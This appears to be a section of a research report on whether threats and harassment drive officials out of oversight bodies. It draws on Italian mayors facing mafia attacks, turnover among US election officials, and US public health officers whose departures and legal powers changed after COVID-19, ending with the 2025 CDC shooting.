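In the basic model, higher pay raises ability because w goes up and the threat stays the same. In practice, the threat may also rise. Better-paid officials have more to lose if caught taking a bribe, which raises c and makes them harder to buy. A group that still wants its favour then has more reason to use force. In the worked example with ρ = 1, raising c from 10 to 12 raises the best threat from 5 to 6.

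Pulejo and Querubín tested this in *Plata y Plomo* (February 2026), using an Italian rule that sets politicians' pay by the size of their town. Towns just above 5,000 residents should be much like towns just below, apart from the pay of the mayor and the cabinet, so a sudden change in attacks at that point is probably a result of the pay. The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) gives the pay increase as 28.6 percent for mayors and other executives. In an earlier version of the study, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) give that figure for mayors only, whose monthly pay rises from €1,953 to €2,511. The pay of other cabinet members more than triples, from about €391 to €1,256.

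The researchers used records of attacks on public officials from 2014 to 2020, which the Italian anti-mafia organisation Avviso Pubblico compiled from news reports. After they excluded incidents such as insults from angry residents, 2,464 criminal attacks remained. Executives in towns just above the threshold were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer at least one attack. That is a large difference, because only about 8 percent of all cabinets elected after 2011 suffered any.

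Mayors accounted for most of the increase, even though their colleagues had the larger pay rise, presumably because mayors have more power over contracts. Attacks on town councillors, whose pay does not change at 5,000 residents, did not change. Several other rules do change at that threshold, including the experience that a town's auditors must have. Pulejo and Querubín found that attacks were already more common before the new auditors took office.

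The researchers could not observe corruption directly, so they looked for three practices that help criminal firms win public works contracts. Towns often price contracts just below the values at which the law requires more competition or police checks for mafia links. Towns with better-paid executives did this less. They also invited over a fifth more firms to bid, and their contractors subcontracted less of the work. Contracts for goods and services, which interest criminal firms less, showed no clear change. All three practices can have innocent explanations, but the results together suggest that better-paid executives did fewer favours for criminals.

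Higher pay did not seem to attract a different sort of mayor, since age, sex, education and occupation were about the same on both sides of the threshold. In towns that kept the same mayor, the clustering of contract prices fell only after the 2011 census led to higher pay. The improvement therefore came mainly from incumbents changing their behaviour, and Pulejo and Querubín found that it faded after three years.

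This gives little support to the model's account of entry, although an extra €558 a month may be too small to change who runs for mayor. It fits better with the model's account of what happens in office. The basic model treats the share of officials who refuse as fixed, but in Italy that share seems to have grown as pay rose, and more officials suffered attacks as a result.

The most important implication for measuring the harm harassment does to an institution is that attacks can be most frequent where officials are doing their jobs well. In both the model and the Italian towns, opponents punish the officials who refuse to comply. A drop in reported threats against an oversight body may mean that its opponents have given up, or that its staff have started giving them what they want. Measuring the harm therefore requires both surveys of threats and evidence about the body's work, such as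 how many adverse findings it publishes and how quickly.

### Where the model may not apply

The model assumes a group that wants something specific, can carry out its threat, and will stop if it gets its way. Much online abuse comes from strangers who make no demand and whom nobody can call off. This abuse can still deter applicants or drive staff out by making the job less attractive. But it gives staff less reason to soften a particular finding than a threat tied to a demand would, unless they believe a milder finding would attract less abuse.

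Applicants in the model also know exactly how large the threat is, whereas real applicants may be badly mistaken. Bondeli (2024), in *Threats of Violence and Political Ambition*, surveyed 4,582 Americans and found that more than three in four overestimated how often local politicians receive death threats against themselves or their families. Telling people that the risk was lower than they had thought made them slightly more willing to run for office and much more willing to support an acquaintance who wanted to run, especially a woman. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, few of whom would ever have stood for election. Even so, the result suggests that people's willingness to enter a job depends on how dangerous it seems, and that alarming publicity could deter more people than the actual risk justifies.

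Some people want a public post for reasons other than money, but the model leaves those reasons out. Suppose someone who could earn 18 privately values the work itself at 4. With w = 20 and a threat of 5, the post is worth 19 to that person, who still applies. The model counts only 15 and predicts that the person won't apply. A body that recruits committed people may therefore withstand threats that would empty an ordinary office.

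There is some evidence of this from Germany. Alizade, Ellger and colleagues (2026), in *Does political violence undermine descriptive representation?*, studied party lists in 2,079 municipalities and found no link between attacks on politicians in the year before an election and a fall in the share of women candidates. They then ran survey experiments with 3,590 people, some of whom read that crimes against local politicians were increasing. Reading this did not make women with a strong interest in politics less willing to run, but it may have discouraged women with little interest, and so reduced the wider group from which future candidates might come. Because the party-list study measured only the share of women, it would not have detected a threat that deterred women and men equally.

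Threats can also backfire. A smear may persuade the public that its target is honest, or win the target allies. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but argue that an attack remains effective as long as people can't tell whether it came from the pressure group or from a genuine critic. This is plausible for an anonymous accusation of misconduct, but much less so for a death threat, because people are unlikely to mistake one for genuine criticism.

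The model assumes that the recruiter can always fill the job and that each applicant is only slightly less able than the last. In a field as small as AI testing, the loss could be larger than the formula implies. The model also includes only a single official and no employer, so it cannot show when a university or funder would close a programme, although similar reasoning applies. An employer that values a programme at 20 would keep it if defending it cost 15 and close it if defending it cost 25, however brave the staff were.

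The greatest uncertainty is how far evidence about organised crime applies to online abuse. Pulejo and Querubín's data include only one homicide in seven years, and 45 percent of the attacks were threats. Many of these incidents look similar to those officials face elsewhere. In April 2015, the deputy mayor of Capaci in Sicily found a letter in his mailbox that read "You are going to die". But he lived in a region where the mafia had killed politicians within living memory, so he had every reason to take it seriously. An AI evaluator who receives the same words from an anonymous account has much less information for judging whether the threat is serious. The Italian and Mexican studies make it credible that fear can change who takes a job and how well an institution works, but the year or more of schooling lost after a murder cannot be used to estimate how many applicants a testing organisation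 would lose after a month of abusive emails.

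## Election officials: do threats drive people out?

American election officials offer the best test of whether threats drive people out. In most counties and towns one person, often a clerk, runs elections and must be replaced on leaving. Surveys of these officials suggest that fear is common and that many know a colleague who quit because of it. Lists of officeholders show a less dramatic change, because turnover was rising long before the wave of threats that followed the 2020 presidential election, which Donald Trump falsely claimed to have won.

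### What officials report

The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) found that 32 percent of officials reported threats, harassment or abuse, compared with 38 percent in 2025. Of the 14 percent who had received threats, 65 percent (about one in eleven of all respondents) had received one in person, most commonly at the office. Twenty-three percent of respondents were concerned about being assaulted at home or at work, and more than half worried that threats and harassment would make it harder to recruit or keep election workers.

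The low response rate, just under one in ten, could distort these figures substantially. The published margin of error of three percentage points covers chance variation in a random sample, but not differences between people who answer a survey and people who ignore it. If officials who had experienced threats, harassment or abuse were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, because the subject mattered to them, a result of 32 percent would mean a true share of 19 percent. If they were half as likely to answer, perhaps because they had grown wary of emails from strangers, the true share would be about 48 percent. The survey data are not enough to determine which estimate is closer.

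The survey also leaves out everyone who has already quit. If threats do drive officials out, those with the worst experiences are the least likely to be in the sample. The drop from 38 to 32 percent in the share reporting abuse may mean that conditions improved, that a different mix of people replied, or that some of the worst-affected officials had left office.

*From Scarcity to Safety* describes a 2024 survey by the Elections & Voting Information Center, a research group at Reed College and Portland State University. In that survey, 30 percent of local election officials reported direct threats, about twice the 14 percent in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey. The surveys took place two years apart, and the two groups may also have asked different questions or reached different people.

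Portland State University's *How Are The Stewards of Democracy Doing* reports, from the same 2024 survey, that 14 percent of officials had considered leaving in the past year because of concerns about their safety, and nearly half knew someone who had left partly out of fear. Very few such departures could produce the second figure, because many officials can know the same person. If one official in 50 had left out of fear and each official knew 30 others, about 45 percent would know at least one who had.

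### Who actually left

In *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024*, Ferrer, Thompson and Orey (2024) avoided the problems of surveys by tracing who held the job. They used state directories, election results and local records to identify 18,644 chief election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions. They recorded turnover when a different person ran the November election than had run it four years earlier. A jurisdiction that went through three officials in between still counted only once, so the measure understates turnover in the offices that changed officials most often.

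By this measure, turnover was 28 percent in 2004, 31 percent in 2008, 34 percent in 2020 and 39 percent in 2022. It rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points every four years up to 2020, a trend that would have taken it to about 35 percent in 2022. Most of the rise since 2004 therefore fits a trend that began before the 2020 threats. The four points above trend in 2022 amount to roughly 250 offices. Ferrer and colleagues found that this was the largest break from the trend in the elections they tested, but turnover had also been 2.6 points above trend in 2016.

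If threats caused all of the excess turnover, they would explain roughly one in ten of the changes of official between 2018 and 2022. The share could be higher, since turnover might otherwise have levelled off. However, the pandemic could account for some of the excess, and half of the period came before the 2020 election.

The figure for 2024 is a cleaner test because all four years it covers came after that election. The Bipartisan Policy Center, which published the original study, updated it in August 2025. States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025) gives the new rate as 40.9 percent, the highest in at least 25 years. Extending the old trend would have given roughly 36 percent, so the gap between actual turnover and the trend had widened slightly.

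Chief election officials became less experienced as turnover rose. The share with six or more years in the role fell from 60 percent in 2006 to 47 percent in 2024. Sixty percent of the officials in charge in 2024 had already run a presidential election in their jurisdiction, compared with 66 percent in 2020 and more than 70 percent in the 2000s.

### Age, pay and a harder job

Election officials are getting older. Ferrer and colleagues cite surveys in which 63 percent of officials were 50 or over from 2004 to 2008, and 74 percent were in 2020. They also matched respondents to the 2020 survey with later records and found that 62 percent of those aged 65 or more had left by early 2024, compared with 36 percent of those between 50 and 65. Ageing explains a slow rise in turnover better than a sudden one. It can also make threats more effective, because an official who already qualifies for a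 pension gives up less by leaving. According to Portland State University, 40 percent of officials will be eligible to retire by 2028.

Election officials earn a modest average of $50,000 to $60,000 a year. When the Brennan Center asked officials in 2026 how they would spend extra money, wages, poll workers and voting equipment were among the most common answers. More than one in five had been denied a budget request. Low pay may well push people out, but it can explain rising turnover only if pay has fallen relative to other jobs, and these figures do not show whether it has.

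Running elections has become more complicated. A 2002 federal law required computerised voter lists, accessible polling places and provisional ballots, and surveys at the time showed that turnover rose between 2004 and 2006. Since then, officials have had to learn to defend their systems against hackers, and state legislatures have changed election rules more often. Many officials do this work with very little help. In 2020, 34 percent of jurisdictions had no full-time election staff.

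Ferrer tested a simple version of the workload explanation in *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention* and found no statistically significant link between changes in the number of election days a jurisdiction ran and changes in its turnover. The study covered 2014 to 2020, when jurisdictions averaged about 2.2 to 2.5 election days a year. However, the number of election days is only part of the job and is a poor measure of how difficult each one is. Ferrer suggests that salary, the political environment and partisan pressure may matter more.

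Complexity and pressure also overlap as reasons for leaving. Some states have introduced criminal penalties for officials who make unintentional mistakes, or made it easier to bombard their offices with frivolous records requests. An official who leaves because of these laws might tell one researcher that the job has become too complicated and tell another that it's too hostile.

### Large and small jurisdictions

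The national average combines two different patterns. In jurisdictions with fewer than 100,000 voting-age residents, which make up 93 percent of the total, turnover rose gradually from 27 percent in 2004 to 40 percent in 2024. In larger jurisdictions, turnover averaged around 35 percent before 2020, with no clear rise, and was as low as 31 percent in 2018. It then jumped to 46 percent in 2022 and was still close to that in 2024.

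Reports of harassment are consistent with this difference, which a cause affecting every office equally could not explain. In a 2022 survey that Ferrer and colleagues cite, 67 percent of officials in jurisdictions with more than 250,000 residents reported harassment, compared with 20 percent in those with fewer than 25,000. Turnover in large jurisdictions also rose when the threats did, but the long climb in small jurisdictions started too early for the 2020 election to have caused it.

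But large jurisdictions differ from small ones in other ways. Holding an election during a pandemic may have been more exhausting in a big city, and the director of a large office may find it easier to get another job. Ferrer and colleagues partly addressed this by matching jurisdictions that Joe Biden won in 2020 with ones of similar population that Trump won. The recent increase was still steeper in the Biden jurisdictions, so size alone does not explain it. This is better evidence for a political cause, because people who believed the election had been stolen had more reason to blame officials in places where Trump lost.

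The comparison between states is weaker. Between 2018 and 2022, turnover rose from 33 to 40 percent in closely contested states and from 32 to 37 percent elsewhere. The two-point difference in these increases could be due to chance, or to jurisdictions in contested states tending to be larger. NOTUS's *Harassment Is Driving Local Election Officials in Swing States Out* reports that turnover among county officials in Michigan, Arizona and Nevada doubled between the 2016–2020 and 2020–2024 periods. Its headline attributes the turnover to harassment, but a count of departures does not show why people left.

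Job satisfaction does not follow the same pattern as turnover. The Elections & Voting Information Center's *Declining Job Satisfaction Among Local Election Administrators* found that satisfaction in the largest jurisdictions dropped by nearly 20 points between 2020 and 2022 but had largely recovered by 2024. In jurisdictions with 5,000 registered voters or fewer, it fell by 16 points and then kept falling, although harassment was less common there. Officials there usually work alone and know many of their voters personally, so a few accusations may hurt more. The recovery in large jurisdictions may partly reflect departures, since surveys of current officials will show higher satisfaction once the unhappiest have left.

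### Did the officials who faced threats leave more often?

Comparisons between types of place are only weak evidence of why individual officials left. Ferrer and colleagues made the most direct test so far by linking their turnover records to a 2023 survey. They used it to identify jurisdictions where the official had experienced threats or harassment, or had heard of someone they knew retiring because of them. If harassment were a major cause of turnover, more officials should have left in those jurisdictions, but turnover was about the same in places with more and less harassment.

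This result deserves considerable weight because the researchers had expected a link and acknowledge that the finding counts against the prevailing view. They also warn that the survey was not designed for this purpose. One weakness is that it may have missed threats against officials who had already left. If a clerk resigned over threats in 2021, her successor answered the survey in 2023 and may not have been threatened, so a place that had lost someone to harassment would look peaceful. The question about acquaintances partly corrects for this, but it also counts places where the official had only heard about harassment elsewhere.

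A better study would ask officials about threats and then check, several years later, which of them were still in office. Ferrer and colleagues did this for age, using the 2020 survey, but no published study appears to have done it for threats.

*From Scarcity to Safety*, a University of Missouri–St. Louis analysis of individual responses to the 2024 survey, found that officials with greater safety concerns were more inclined to leave. Lower job satisfaction accounted for more than half of the estimated effect. Scarce resources also made officials more inclined to leave. In the job-satisfaction study, harassment and a growing workload were each associated with lower satisfaction. Harassment made the larger difference. An official with the greatest increase in workload but no harassment was more likely to be "very satisfied" than one who had experienced harassment but no increase in workload.

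These studies asked about the job and the threats at the same time, so part of the link may exist because people who already dislike their work notice its dangers more. The Missouri team also found that safety concerns reduced satisfaction most among officials with a strong commitment to public service and a strong sense of control over their work. This seems to conflict with the earlier suggestion, about the bribes-and-threats model, that committed people will put up with more. They may be more willing to take a dangerous job but also mind the danger more once they are in it.

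*Turning the Tide on Turnover*, a study of 11 Western states by the political reform group Issue One, is the most detailed source on individual departures. Between November 2020 and November 2025, at least one chief election official left in 211 of 414 counties. About 76 percent of departures were voluntary, 13 percent were due to term limits and 5 percent to lost elections. "Voluntary" covers anyone who chose to go, including people who retired or found a better job, so the 76 percent figure doesn't measure how many left because of threats.

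Issue One found turnover in 80 percent of counties where the 2020 presidential result was within five points, and in 40 percent of those with a margin above 50 points. Threats may not explain all of this difference, because a closely contested county can be a more stressful place to run an election even if nobody threatens the staff. All 15 counties in Arizona, a closely contested state, recorded a change, but the method exaggerates turnover there because most of the counties have two chief officials and a change in either one counted.

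Some officials did say that hostility had driven them out. Leslie Hoffman, the recorder in Yavapai County, Arizona, left in 2022 after nearly ten years and told a news outlet that threats and harassment had contributed. Lisa Marra resigned as elections director in Cochise County, Arizona, in 2023, citing working conditions she called "physically and emotionally threatening". Part of the pressure came from her own employers, the county supervisors, who had illegally asked her to hand over ballots for a hand count. Election sceptics ridiculed and intimidated her successor, Bob Bartelsmeyer, which aggravated a health problem, and he left after less than six months. He stayed in the profession, returning to his old job running elections in La Paz County.

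According to an earlier Brennan Center survey report, the entire staff of one office resigned in August 2022, and at least one of them cited threats in her resignation letter. Cases like this show that threats make some officials leave. The national records suggest that threats account for a modest share of total turnover, and probably a larger share in big or politically contested jurisdictions, but no study has yet measured how large.

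### Did elections get worse?

Even many departures would reduce oversight capacity only if the new officials were less able to do the work, and most of them had election experience. Parks (2025) reported in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* that close to 60 percent of replacements had worked in elections before and almost 80 percent had worked in government. In large jurisdictions, where departures had jumped, Ferrer and colleagues found that officials who took over after 2022 averaged 11 years' experience in elections. Many had been deputies to the person they replaced. But about two in five replacements nationally had never worked in elections, and promoting a deputy leaves the deputy's job to fill.

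*Democratic Resilience and Sociotechnical Shocks* (2025) similarly distinguishes individual officials from their offices. Losing one official's knowledge may have little effect on an election, but earlier research found that offices with more knowledgeable and motivated staff perform better. An office might therefore cope with one departure but struggle after several.

In a preliminary analysis, Ferrer and colleagues found no noticeable fall in voter participation where the chief official had changed. This offers limited reassurance, because turnout depends much more on the candidates and the closeness of the race than on who runs the office. Long queues, misprinted ballots and late results would be better measures of the effect of turnover.

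Pinal County, Arizona, had serious problems running elections while its elections directors kept changing. One director left in January 2021 for a job with Nevada's secretary of state. In August 2022 a programming error led to misprinted ballots, and within days the county announced that the new director, David Frisk, no longer worked there. His replacement, Virginia Ross, retired that November after the county certified results that she knew contained discrepancies. The next director resigned in June 2023, alleging intimidation and attacks on her reputation. The county recorder then took over and ran the 2024 elections without major problems.

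Inexperience may well have contributed to the mistakes, since Frisk and his two successors each served less than seven months. But the first departure was for another job, and the allegations of intimidation came after the errors. Pinal County is therefore better evidence that rapid turnover is dangerous than that threats caused this failure. The county recovered under an official who already worked there, which suggests that such damage can be temporary.

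Election administration showed little sign of decline nationally in 2024, when turnover among officials was at its highest. Parks cites survey data in which almost nine in ten voters thought the election was run well. This is mainly evidence about the work voters can see, such as managing queues, because they would not notice a missed security check.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test because much of the pressure came from the federal government. *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (Nissenbaum, 2026), published the day before the vote, described widespread anxiety in election offices and reported that federal agents had visited some of them and pressed them to set ballots aside. Voting still went well. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reported mostly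 sporadic and familiar problems, including administrative mistakes in Milwaukee and in Leavenworth County, Kansas.

The most serious fault was in Westchester County, New York, where ballot scanners refused to accept ballots. KSL's *Election Day unfolds with relatively few problems including weather, machine issues* reports that someone had updated the program after staff had prepared and tested the machines. Voters could still cast ballots, which staff stored for later counting, and the county executive promised an investigation into what he called a "debacle". In Broward County, Florida, a faulty safety feature delayed voting by 20 minutes, and some people left before they could vote. An experienced team might avoid changing software after a test, but neither report links these faults to staff turnover. Establishing that link would require comparing error rates under new and long-serving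 officials.

A smooth election is also only partial proof that the system is sound. Voting Rights Lab's *Lessons From the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits months of planning by local officials, but points out that wide margins in many important races left untested weaknesses that a closer result could have exposed. For example, a miscount of 200 votes would not change the outcome of a race won by 20,000.

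Hostility has also changed how the remaining officials work. Portland State University found that 30 percent had become less likely to engage with the public and 42 percent had changed policies or procedures in response to threats. Some of those changes may have improved security, but they also cost money. The elections office in Durham County, North Carolina, has installed bulletproof glass, panic buttons and a separate exhaust system for its mailroom in case of hazardous chemicals. Withdrawing from the public is more worrying, because officials need to explain how they count votes if they want sceptical voters to believe the result.

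The character of the replacements may matter more in the long run than their experience. In Shasta County, California, Cathy Darling Allen retired in 2024 after nearly 20 years in charge of elections, saying she had heart failure and needed to avoid the stress of the job. Her successor resigned for health reasons within a year. The county's supervisors then appointed Clint Curtis, who, according to Issue One, has embraced fringe theories associated with election deniers. Election Reformers Network's *Many election officials subjected to unethical political pressure, want nonpartisan reform* (2026) found that many serving officials worry about newcomers who put their party ahead of impartial administration. Such a newcomer could know the job well and run an orderly polling day, so the loss of oversight capacity would appear only when a losing candidate asked the official not to certify the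 result.

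## Public health staff: losing people and losing legal powers

American health officers run state and local health departments. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, most could quarantine people who might spread a dangerous disease, and in an emergency many could close schools or order people to wear masks. During the pandemic, hundreds left their jobs, and legislatures in about half the states reduced their powers. Election offices lost staff but largely kept their legal duties, so public health is a better case for studying whether hostility can also reduce an institution's authority.

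### Who left in 2020

*Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone and colleagues, 2022) combined two sources covering March 2020 to January 2021. One was a database of officials who had left or might leave, built from a list kept by journalists and searches of local news, board minutes and social media. The other was a survey that the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) sent to all 2,430 local health departments. Only 583 of them (24 percent) replied, and the worst-affected departments may have been either the most eager to reply or too busy to do so.

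Of the departments that replied, 335 (57 percent) reported some harassment, making 1,499 reports in all. The survey counted each kind of harassment once for each type of target (the department, its leader or other staff), however often it occurred, so 200 abusive emails to one director added no more to the total than a single email. The most common kind was general backlash on social media, which included Facebook groups calling for an official's dismissal, and some of that was surely ordinary criticism. Nine percent of departments reported direct threats to the safety of their leader or the leader's family. Seven percent reported doxxing of the leader, and 2 percent reported demonstrations at the leader's home or another private place.

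The database contained 222 officials who had left: 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 were dismissed and 24 left in other ways. Ward and colleagues found reports of harassment in 80 of these cases, or 36 percent. In the survey, 43 percent of departments reported harassment of their leader, so there is no sign that the officials who left were harassed more than those who stayed. But 36 percent is probably too low, because news reports miss harassment that officials don't disclose.

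Thirty officials in the database had received direct threats, and ten of them left. These figures don't show what share of all threatened officials stay, because the database left out officials who stayed unless their departure had been in prospect. Someone who received a death threat and quietly carried on would not appear. Of the 34 officials in the database who stayed, 32 had experienced harassment, which is probably part of the reason they made the news.

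In the survey, 25 departments also reported losing a total of 32 leaders who resigned, moved to another post or lost their jobs because of political conflict over the pandemic. If the same share of the departments that didn't reply had lost a leader this way, the national total would be about 100 departments, which is substantial compared with the 222 departures of all kinds. However, political conflict is much broader than harassment, and includes a county board sacking a director whose policies it disliked.

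In individual accounts, harassment is hard to separate from other reasons for resigning. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* (Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge, 2026) analysed 50 newspaper articles describing 87 incidents and 28 resignations. In one incident, a man wrote to the sheriff asking for weapons and a venue for a duel with Tamalee St. James Robinson, a public health officer. She resigned, overwhelmed by hate mail, hostile posts and protests outside her office, and by the pandemic workload. Another director left to protect her children after being offered a promising nursing job. Former officials interviewed for *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* said they left because of politicisation, burnout, a failing public health system and a lack of support from county commissioners.

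Ward and colleagues report that several states, including Colorado, Washington and Montana, responded to these vacancies by putting multiple counties under one official. By September 2021, at least 303 leaders had left, and KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* reports that one in five Americans had lost a local health leader.

### The wider workforce

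Leaders were easier to find and blame than their staff. In the 2021 wave of PH WINS, a national survey of state and local public health workers, 41 percent of executives said people outside their department had bullied, threatened or harassed them, compared with 16 percent of the whole workforce (GlobeNewswire, *National Survey Public Health Professionals Pushed to Limit*). *The Role of Harassment in the Mental Well-being of Local Public Health* (McCall, Alford and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey and found that local staff who had experienced harassment were more likely to intend to leave and rated their mental health lower. As with the surveys of election officials, unhappiness at work could partly explain both the reports of harassment and these other answers.

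Harassment does not seem to have raised the overall share of public health workers who want to leave. *Workplace Perceptions and Experiences Related to COVID-19 Response Efforts* (Hare Bork, Robins and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 percent of workers in the 2021 wave were considering leaving within a year for reasons other than retirement, and 44 percent were considering leaving or retiring within five. The overall share was similar to that in earlier waves, although three quarters of those considering leaving had begun to do so since the pandemic started. KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat* reports that nearly half of workers had planned to leave or retire within five years even before the pandemic, most often because of low pay. The pandemic may therefore have changed why workers wanted to leave more than how many wanted to.

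According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left*, 46 percent of the 2017 workforce had left by 2021, the year of the survey. More than half of that period was before the pandemic.

In late 2024, three quarters of public health workers intended to stay for at least another year, a larger share than in previous waves of the survey. In March 2026, 4,827 of the same respondents completed a follow-up survey, the de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026). One in four planned to leave within a year, much the same as in 2024, but among those planning to leave, the share naming job instability as a main reason had doubled from 11 to 22 percent. Forty-seven percent of all respondents said outside politics was harming their unit's work, and 41 percent said their unit's budget had got worse.

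The later waves contain little about harassment. *Surveying the State and Local Government Public Health Workforce* (Robins, Popalis and colleagues) explains that the 2024 survey shifted its focus from subjects such as harassment and trauma to well-being, flexibility and benefits. NACCHO's surveys provide some of the missing data. *When Protecting the Public's Health Turns into Threats Against Public Health* (Davis, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven in ten local departments experienced harassment between March 2020 and September 2022, and three in ten did in 2023. The first period is two and a half times as long, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't account for all of it. In 2023, six percent of departments lost or reassigned leaders or staff because of political pressure over health measures.

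### What the new laws removed

Counts of states that limited health powers range from 21 to 43, mainly because researchers counted different things. By September 2021, KFF Health News had found 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public health authority. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) at Temple University applied a narrower test and found that by May 2022, 21 states had new or amended laws limiting the power of governors and state agencies to issue emergency health orders. Its broader study, *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023), found that legislators had introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority and enacted 191 of them, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. The 191 laws include some that only regulated how officials used particular measures; 65 reduced emergency authority and 17 expanded it.

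Some of the laws moved decisions from health officials to elected politicians. KFF Health News reports that Idaho's county commissioners can now veto countywide health orders, and that Kansas gives school boards, not health officials, the power to close schools. Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to overturn health orders. Other laws banned or restricted specific health measures. Arkansas banned most mask mandates, although a judge later blocked the law. Montana severely restricted quarantine and isolation, and local governments there can lose 20 percent of some grants if they adopt health rules stricter than the state's.

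Officials who lose authority can also lose information. After Indiana's legislature gave county commissioners the power to review health orders, David Welsh, the health officer in rural Ripley County, said that people immediately stopped calling him to report violations because they knew the commissioners could overrule him. Overseers who rely on tips may therefore learn less once informants doubt that the overseers can act, even if their staff and budget stay the same.

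Most of these limits seem to have lasted. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that more than half the states have changed their public health powers, and that at least 15 laws in 11 states restrict declarations of health emergencies. Legislatures were still adding limits in 2025. According to ASTHO, the association of state and territorial health officials, Montana barred local health boards from requiring vaccines or medication as part of quarantine, and Utah took away health departments' power to use "orders of constraint", which can prohibit gatherings in a declared emergency.

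### Did hostility cause the laws?

Harassment of public health officials was widespread in 2020, and most of the laws limiting their powers followed from 2021 onwards. But lockdowns and mask mandates came before both, and opposition to those measures is enough to explain why some people threatened officials and others voted for the laws.

The content of the laws supports this explanation. Many of them limited governors as well as health officers, and a grudge against a county health director would not lead a legislature to restrain the governor. The Network for Public Health Law's *Analysis of State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) counted 61 laws restricting emergency orders by governors, state health officials or local ones. In Kansas, where a Republican legislature faced a Democratic governor, one former official said lawmakers had wanted to punish the governor and "public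 health got caught in the middle". A national campaign also contributed, and KFF Health News found that a model bill promoted by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, appeared to have inspired dozens of state bills. Legislators could copy that bill whether or not anyone in their state had threatened a health officer.

Hostility may still have made the laws easier to pass. When North Dakota's legislature considered several bills to limit health powers in 2021, the state had no health director to argue against them, because three had resigned the year before. Renae Moch, the public health director in Bismarck, testified against a ban on mask mandates and then received a flood of hate mail and demands for her dismissal. The backlash could well have discouraged other officials from testifying, but it probably didn't decide the outcome, because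 legislators had enough votes to override the governor's veto of the ban.

The laws also gave officials a reason to leave. Welsh was considering stepping down after more than 25 years, and the head of the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, described the legislation as the last straw for many experienced officials. Some departures after 2020 may therefore have resulted from lost powers rather than threats.

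To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare states with similar politics and restrictions but different amounts of harassment, and no published study appears to have done so. For now, the laws are good evidence that an oversight body can lose authority in a political conflict, but not that harassment causes the loss.

Threats can also reduce authority more directly, if officials stop using the powers they still have. NPR reports that some officials have become more reluctant to use their powers, and that some had experienced harassment and threats over COVID-19. It is plausible that the threats caused the reluctance, but nobody has measured this, and a cautious official may also have lost political support or changed their mind about the measures. Such caution, like the loss of powers, could explain part of the fall in harassment after 2022, because officials who issue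 fewer unpopular orders give people less reason to threaten them.

### Were legislatures right to intervene?

Supporters of the laws object that calling them damage to an institution assumes the institution should have had those powers. Closing a school involves weighing infections against children's education and parents' income, and medical training doesn't give anyone special authority to make that trade-off for a whole county. Emergency powers allowed a governor, often acting through an appointed health official, to make such decisions for months. *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response* reports that Republican legislators in the state argued these powers were meant for short crises such as hurricanes. The governor there still held them after lifting all statewide restrictions on the general public in July 2021.

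Some people who did not want to punish experts also make this argument. James Hodge, who directs a centre for public health law at Arizona State University, told NPR he was "fine with" building more accountability into the use of the most restrictive measures. The legislators who voted for the limits also have to stand for election, unlike most health officers.

Public health groups reply that many of the laws reach well beyond the decisions that provoked them. Karen Sullivan, a health officer in Montana, worried that she would be unable to order quarantine during a future outbreak of measles or whooping cough. Such laws can also last for decades. In 1989, during the AIDS crisis, Oregon banned employers from requiring health workers to get an HIV vaccine if one ever became available. Because of that law, the state could not require health workers to get a COVID-19 vaccine 32 years later.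 Wayne Fawbush, the Democratic legislator who sponsored the law, said he would not have pushed it through had he known.

The objection is strong against officials who claim a right to keep all the powers they had in 2020, but it applies better to some laws than to others. If a state requires the legislature to renew any health order after 30 days, an officer can still act on the first day of an outbreak, and elected politicians decide whether the restrictions continue. A ban on quarantine prevents the officer from quarantining anyone even on the first day, however strong the evidence. Both laws may be legitimate, since a legislature is entitled to prefer liberty to disease control, but the ban reduces oversight capacity far more.

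### The attack on the CDC

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, issues few orders to the public, but its advice on vaccines made it a target too. On 8 August 2025 a gunman fired at its Atlanta headquarters, hitting six buildings and killing David Rose, a police officer who responded to the attack. Garcia (2025), a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter that more than 500 rounds were fired. Haslett and Kekatos (2025), in *1 week after deadly shooting at CDC*, report that officials said the suspect had expressed discontent with the COVID-19 vaccine.

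Some staff worked from home for the following week. GPB (2025), Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that one CDC campus was mostly empty on the Monday when employees learned that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, was meeting the agency's director. Kennedy had long criticised the CDC and its vaccine policy. On 20 August more than 750 current and former employees of his department sent a letter to him and to Congress. The letter accused him of being "complicit in dismantling America's public health infrastructure", partly by questioning the integrity of CDC staff and making false claims about vaccines (WBHM, *After the CDC shooting, federal workers pressure RFK Jr. for more protections*). The signatories also asked him to guarantee their safety, and set a deadline of 2 September.

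A department spokesperson replied that Kennedy had gone to Atlanta to offer his support and "reaffirm his deep respect" for CDC staff (FOX 13 News, *Hundreds of HHS staff sign letter*). Two days after the deadline, Kennedy told a Senate committee that the CDC was the most corrupt agency in his department and perhaps in the government, according to a letter from the Democratic senators Warnock and Ossoff (2025). Eight months after the shooting, the bullet holes were still there. In *Letter to HHS Sec. on CDC Campus Repairs and Improvements* (2026), Senator Ossoff's office asked for an update on repairs and security and said that 150 blast-resistant windows had been damaged.

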